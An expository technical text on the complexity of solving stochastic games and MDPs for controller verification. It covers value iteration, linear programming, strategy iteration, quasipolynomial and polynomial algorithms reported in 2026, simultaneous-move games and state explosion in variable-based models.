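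Grover and colleagues prove upper bounds without matching lower bounds, so they do not show that the problem needs this much time. The patrol robot example clearly needs less, because about 30 repeated squarings of 0.999 (0.999², 0.999⁴, 0.999⁸ and so on) are enough to reach exponents in the hundreds of millions. The same shortcut works for larger models as long as the opponent's best moves stay the same from one layer to the next. When they keep changing, the program has to find where they change, which may again mean solving the layers one by one.

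### Slow value iteration and fast linear programs

A problem can be in P even if a popular method for solving it, such as value iteration, takes exponential time. Suppose a machine has to pass 30 stages. At each stage it moves on with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the first stage, and after the last stage it ends in B or G with equal probability. The probability of ending in B is 0.5. But the machine takes about 2.1 billion steps on average to finish, and each round of value iteration accounts for only one more step. After a million rounds, the lower bound on this probability is still about 0.0002.

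Each additional stage doubles the number of rounds value iteration needs but adds only one variable to the linear program. An exact solver finds the answer easily because all 30 stages have the same value. Two-sided value iteration has the same problem because its upper bound falls just as slowly. It is still the better default because most practical models do not behave like this. In the published comparison, value iteration failed on an artificial model with only 61 states, so even small models can have this problem.

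An algorithm for linear programs is weakly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the input, and strongly polynomial if the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and inequalities (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The ellipsoid method, the first polynomial algorithm for linear programs, is weakly polynomial, as was every other known polynomial algorithm until OpenAI's models found a strongly polynomial one in November 2026.

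For a fixed controller, this means that the number of operations can be bounded using only the numbers of states and moves. Replacing a probability of 0.9 by 0.999999 makes each multiplication take a little longer but does not add any. The result applies directly to the linear programs for the worst failure probability, the expected breaking point and interval probabilities. The bounds of Zhong and Ye were already strongly polynomial, but only for a fixed discount factor, which safety and reachability requirements do not have. The new bound describes only how the number of operations grows with the size of the model, so it does not establish how quickly the algorithm runs on real models.

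In the same batch, OpenAI's models disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method. This method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region that the inequalities describe. The conjecture was that some polynomial limits the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other. Since it is false, a simplex method that visits only exact corners cannot always finish in polynomial time.

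This is no reason to distrust simplex solvers. Huiberts says that the smallest counterexample has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and that real solvers also change the bounds slightly as they go. She and her colleagues have proved that simplex methods that make such changes run in polynomial time.

If every run of the MDP ends whatever the opponent does, any two corners of the dual linear program are connected by a path with at most as many edges as there are states. This is because each corner corresponds to a deterministic memoryless policy, and changing the move in one state leads at most to a neighbouring corner. The simplex method can still take a longer path, because it moves only to corners that are at least as good.

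### Short proofs for both answers

If the controller has not been fixed, the inequalities no longer form a linear program. Deciding whether some controller can guarantee a given probability of success is still in both NP and coNP, because each player has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic.

In the earlier junction example, the opponent chooses between two doors, and a passage leads from the left door to the right one. The controller's best guarantee from the junction is 0.63. To prove that it can guarantee at least 0.6, we write down its policy, which is to take the passage at the left door and go straight through the right door. Anyone can check this by fixing the policy and solving the opponent's MDP with a linear program, which gives 0.63. To prove that the controller cannot guarantee 0.65, we write down the opponent's policy, which is always to send the robot left.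 The linear program for the controller's MDP also gives 0.63, which is below 0.65.

Both proofs are short because a policy of this kind is a list with one action per state. Finding the right list is hard because two actions in each of 100 states give about 10³⁰ possible lists.

The problem's membership in both NP and coNP was an early sign that it might be easy. If any of the hardest problems in NP were also in coNP, the two classes would be equal, which most researchers doubt. Linear programming and testing whether a number is prime were also known to be in both classes before they were shown to be in P.

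Some special cases are easier to solve. *Finding Optimal Strategies of Almost Acyclic Simple Stochatic Games* (2014) notes that a game without chance can be solved in almost linear time. For games with chance, there is an algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with the number of states where chance decides. A large model with a few unreliable actions is therefore much easier to solve, in theory, than a small one where everything is uncertain.

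### From subexponential to polynomial time

For general games, the first major improvement on exponential time came from Ludwig in 1995. Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*, describes the method and its successors. It is a randomised form of strategy iteration:

1. Start with any policy of one player.
2. Remove a random action that this policy doesn't use, and solve the smaller game in the same way.
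3. Put the action back. If switching to it brings no improvement, the policy is optimal.
4. Otherwise, make the switch and start again from the improved policy.

Let n be the number of this player's states and m the total number of actions in those states. If every state has two actions, the expected number of improvements is at most e^(2√n). For 100 states, that is about 500 million improvements, compared with about 10³⁰ policies. Björklund and Vorobyov extended the method to any number of actions, with a bound of e^O(√(n ln(m/√n))), where O(…) hides a constant factor. Zwick proved a better bound for the same algorithm, e^O(√(n ln(m/n))), which only a much more complicated algorithm had achieved before. With a fixed number of actions per state, the exponent in Zwick's bound grows like √n instead of √(n ln n).

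The next improvement came from treating the game as a search for a fixed point. Value iteration takes a list of estimates, one per state, and returns an updated list. The game's values are the fixed point, the list that an update leaves unchanged. In a discounted game, or one that stops with a small probability κ at every step, an update brings any two lists closer together. If they differ by at most x in every state, the updated lists differ by at most (1 − κ)x.

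Repeated updates converge, but with a stopping probability of κ they need up to about (1/κ) · ln(1/ε) rounds to get within ε of the fixed point. Condon's method of removing end components sets κ below (1/4)ⁿ for a game with n states. For 27 states, 1/κ is about 10¹⁶, and it quadruples with each additional state.

In October 2026, Soleymani and Farina published *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, which replaces repeated updates with a shrinking box. Each value starts with a range from 0 to 1, so the box of possible lists of values is a cube with sides of length 1. In every round, the program cuts an eighth of the current length off each side, at either the bottom or the top. At least one of the two cuts never removes the true value, since it can't lie in both the lowest and the highest eighth of its range. The sides are shorter than one millionth after 104 rounds and shorter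 than (1/4)²⁷ after 281.

The difficulty is deciding where to cut. An update from the centre of the box may raise a state's estimate only because the estimates of its successors are too high, so the direction of the change does not show which side of the centre the value is on. Soleymani and Farina find the direction in two stages:

- The program splits the states into two halves and solves each half by the same method, holding the estimates of the other half at the centre of the box. The combined result shows where to cut, but it is reliable only for values extremely close to one end of their range.
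- The program repeats this weak test on many modified boxes and takes a majority vote. This is boosting, a technique from machine learning for combining many weak rules into a strong one, and it makes the test reliable for the whole outer eighth.

If the test fails because the value is about equally far from all the faces of the box, the centre is already a good enough answer.

The total number of operations and updates is at most

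(log(1/(κε)))^(C · log² n),

where C is a constant and n is now the number of all states. The bound contains only the logarithm of 1/κ, so a stopping probability of (1/4)ⁿ contributes a factor proportional to n instead of 4ⁿ. Rounding the result then gives the exact values of the original game. Repeated halving leads from n states to one in about log₂ n levels, which is why the exponent contains logarithms of n instead of n itself.

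A bound of this kind is called quasipolynomial. For games it amounts to e^O(log³ n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than e^(2√n) in the long run. The long run starts late, as we can see by setting all the hidden constants to 1:

| States | Trying every policy, 2ⁿ | Random removal, e^(2√n) | Shrinking box, e^(ln³ n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10⁸ | 10⁴² |
| 10,000 | 10³⁰¹⁰ | 10⁸⁷ | 10³³⁹ |
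| 100 million | 10 to the power 30 million | 10⁸⁶⁸⁶ | 10²⁷¹⁵ |

The shrinking-box method has a lower worst-case bound than random removal only above a few million states, where both bounds are too high to be useful. In practice, strategy iteration usually needs few rounds. The new algorithm mattered because it made a polynomial-time algorithm seem much more likely to exist.

OpenAI's models separately found quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, which are listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October release. In a mean-payoff game, the players compete over a long-run average, such as the disturbance frequency. *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) had shown that stochastic mean-payoff games have a polynomial algorithm if and only if reachability games do. The same translation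 works for quasipolynomial algorithms. According to Soleymani and Farina, OpenAI's algorithms rely on the fact that raising the inputs of an update never lowers its outputs. The shrinking box works without this property, so it also applies to problems that do not come from games.

Both results were out of date within two months. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the optimal policy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, where the players have opposed aims, move in turn and see the state. This puts the threshold question in P and settles a problem open since Condon's work around 1990.

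### Consequences for designing a controller

A designer needs a policy as well as a value. In a discounted game, optimal policies can be computed from the values in linear time. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) proves that with long-run average payoffs, even without chance, finding the policies from the values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from the beginning. Knowing one player's optimal policy doesn't help find the other's either. The best reply to it can be computed quickly, but a different opponent may be able to exploit that reply. So a designer who has computed the lowest frequency of disturbances with which an opponent can succeed does not yet have the controller that forces the opponent to disturb that often.

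The polynomial algorithm should also simplify the search for the controller with the highest worst-case breaking point, although this is an inference, not a published result. Grover and colleagues use a series of quadratic programs, each of which requires the exact values from the one before. They obtain each value one binary digit at a time, starting with the first, using an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that solves any problem in NP in one step. In practice they would use a SAT solver, software that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions.

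Each of these quadratic programs describes an ordinary turn-based game in which the values from the previous step serve as final payoffs. A polynomial-time algorithm for such games makes the oracle unnecessary. The values get longer with each disturbance, but only by a polynomial number of digits. The whole search would then take time polynomial in the model's size and k, as it does for a fixed controller. With only the quasipolynomial algorithms, it would have taken quasipolynomial time.

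By the same reasoning, computing the worst-case frequency should move from NP to P when the controller can be chosen, because that method solves a limited number of reachability and long-run-average games. However, the number of steps can still be exponential if k is written in binary.

The inference doesn't extend to the expected breaking point. There the opponent has two aims, to reach a certain failure probability and to keep the average number of disturbances low, so an algorithm that computes a single value for each state does not directly solve the problem. Both players may also need to randomise.

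In practice, SAT solvers and two-sided value iteration may remain faster than an algorithm with a polynomial bound. Smoothed analysis helps explain why a method with very slow worst cases can still work well. It measures the expected running time after small random changes to the numbers in the input. This time is short if the slow cases depend on those numbers having exact values. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind, but for games without chance.

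### Moves at the same time

The polynomial algorithm does not cover games in which both players move at once. Guessing a policy and checking it also fails there, because a policy can be too long to write down. In the snowball game, the player does best by running with a tiny probability. In larger games, that probability may have to be as small as 1/2^(2ⁿ), which takes 2ⁿ binary digits to write out, or more than a billion digits when n = 30.

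Earlier researchers found a shorter notation for such probabilities, similar to the way a calculator displays very small numbers. The guess then became short, but checking it still required an NP oracle. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, remove the oracle. They distinguish three questions, and their results hold both for reaching a target and for long-run averages:

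| Question | Earlier upper bound | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Find the value to within ε | TFNP with an NP oracle | TFNP |
| Is the value above or below a limit, if it is at least ε away? | NP and coNP, each with an NP oracle | NP and coNP |
| Is the value at least the limit, however close? | PSPACE | ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ |

TFNP contains search problems that always have a solution, and for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. ∃ℝ contains the questions that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and co-∃ℝ is another name for ∀ℝ, the class that came up for models with unlimited parameters. (For reaching a target, the earlier bound on the exact question was already co-∃ℝ.)

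Asadi and Chatterjee show that the exact question is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications gives a positive number. That number can be far too long to write out. For example, starting with 2 and squaring 30 times gives a number with 323 million decimal digits. The repeated squaring for the patrol robot has the same problem if we want every digit.

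The only lower bound listed for approximation is that computing an approximate answer is at least as hard as solving turn-based games. Turn-based games are now known to be in P, so this bound is no longer evidence of difficulty, and a polynomial-time algorithm for approximation may also exist.

For simultaneous-move games without a discount, the bound on the shrinking box's running time is exponential. Approximating such a game may require a discount factor that differs from 1 by a gap κ as small as 1 in 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which makes the logarithm of 1/κ exponential, and the bound with it. The method does work for simultaneous-move games with a discount, and for turn-based games, where a stopping probability of (1/4)ⁿ is small enough. Checking a finished controller, even a randomised one, is unaffected because solving the opponent's MDP is still in P.

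### Models described by variables

All these bounds depend on the number of states, but engineers rarely list the states. They describe a model by its variables, as in the PRISM language, and a model with n yes-or-no variables can have 2ⁿ states. With 40 variables, storing one 8-byte floating-point estimate per state can take 8.8 terabytes. Another variable adds only a line or two to the description but can double the memory. This growth, known as state explosion, is why a problem in P can be infeasible to solve even for a model whose description fits on one page.

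In the collision-avoidance task, three objects on a 12 × 12 grid had almost three million possible arrangements. A fourth object would raise this to 430 million.

To rule out an algorithm that always works directly on the short description, researchers often rely on an unproven assumption. A common choice was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that no algorithm can solve certain problems in substantially less than exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved it, as Science Official reported in *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). It is therefore no longer safe to base a lower bound on the hypothesis.

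For MDPs described by variables, no such assumption is needed. Deciding whether some policy reaches a target with at least a given probability is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. The opponent's search for the worst disturbances is a problem of this kind.

This lower bound applies to the worst case over all descriptions. Many models have structure that a program can use, such as components that rarely interact or states that are equivalent for the requirement. Exploring only the states that affect the bounds can also help, as it did for the larger cloud model. But no method works reliably for every model, so an engineer usually finds out whether a check is feasible by trying to build the model.
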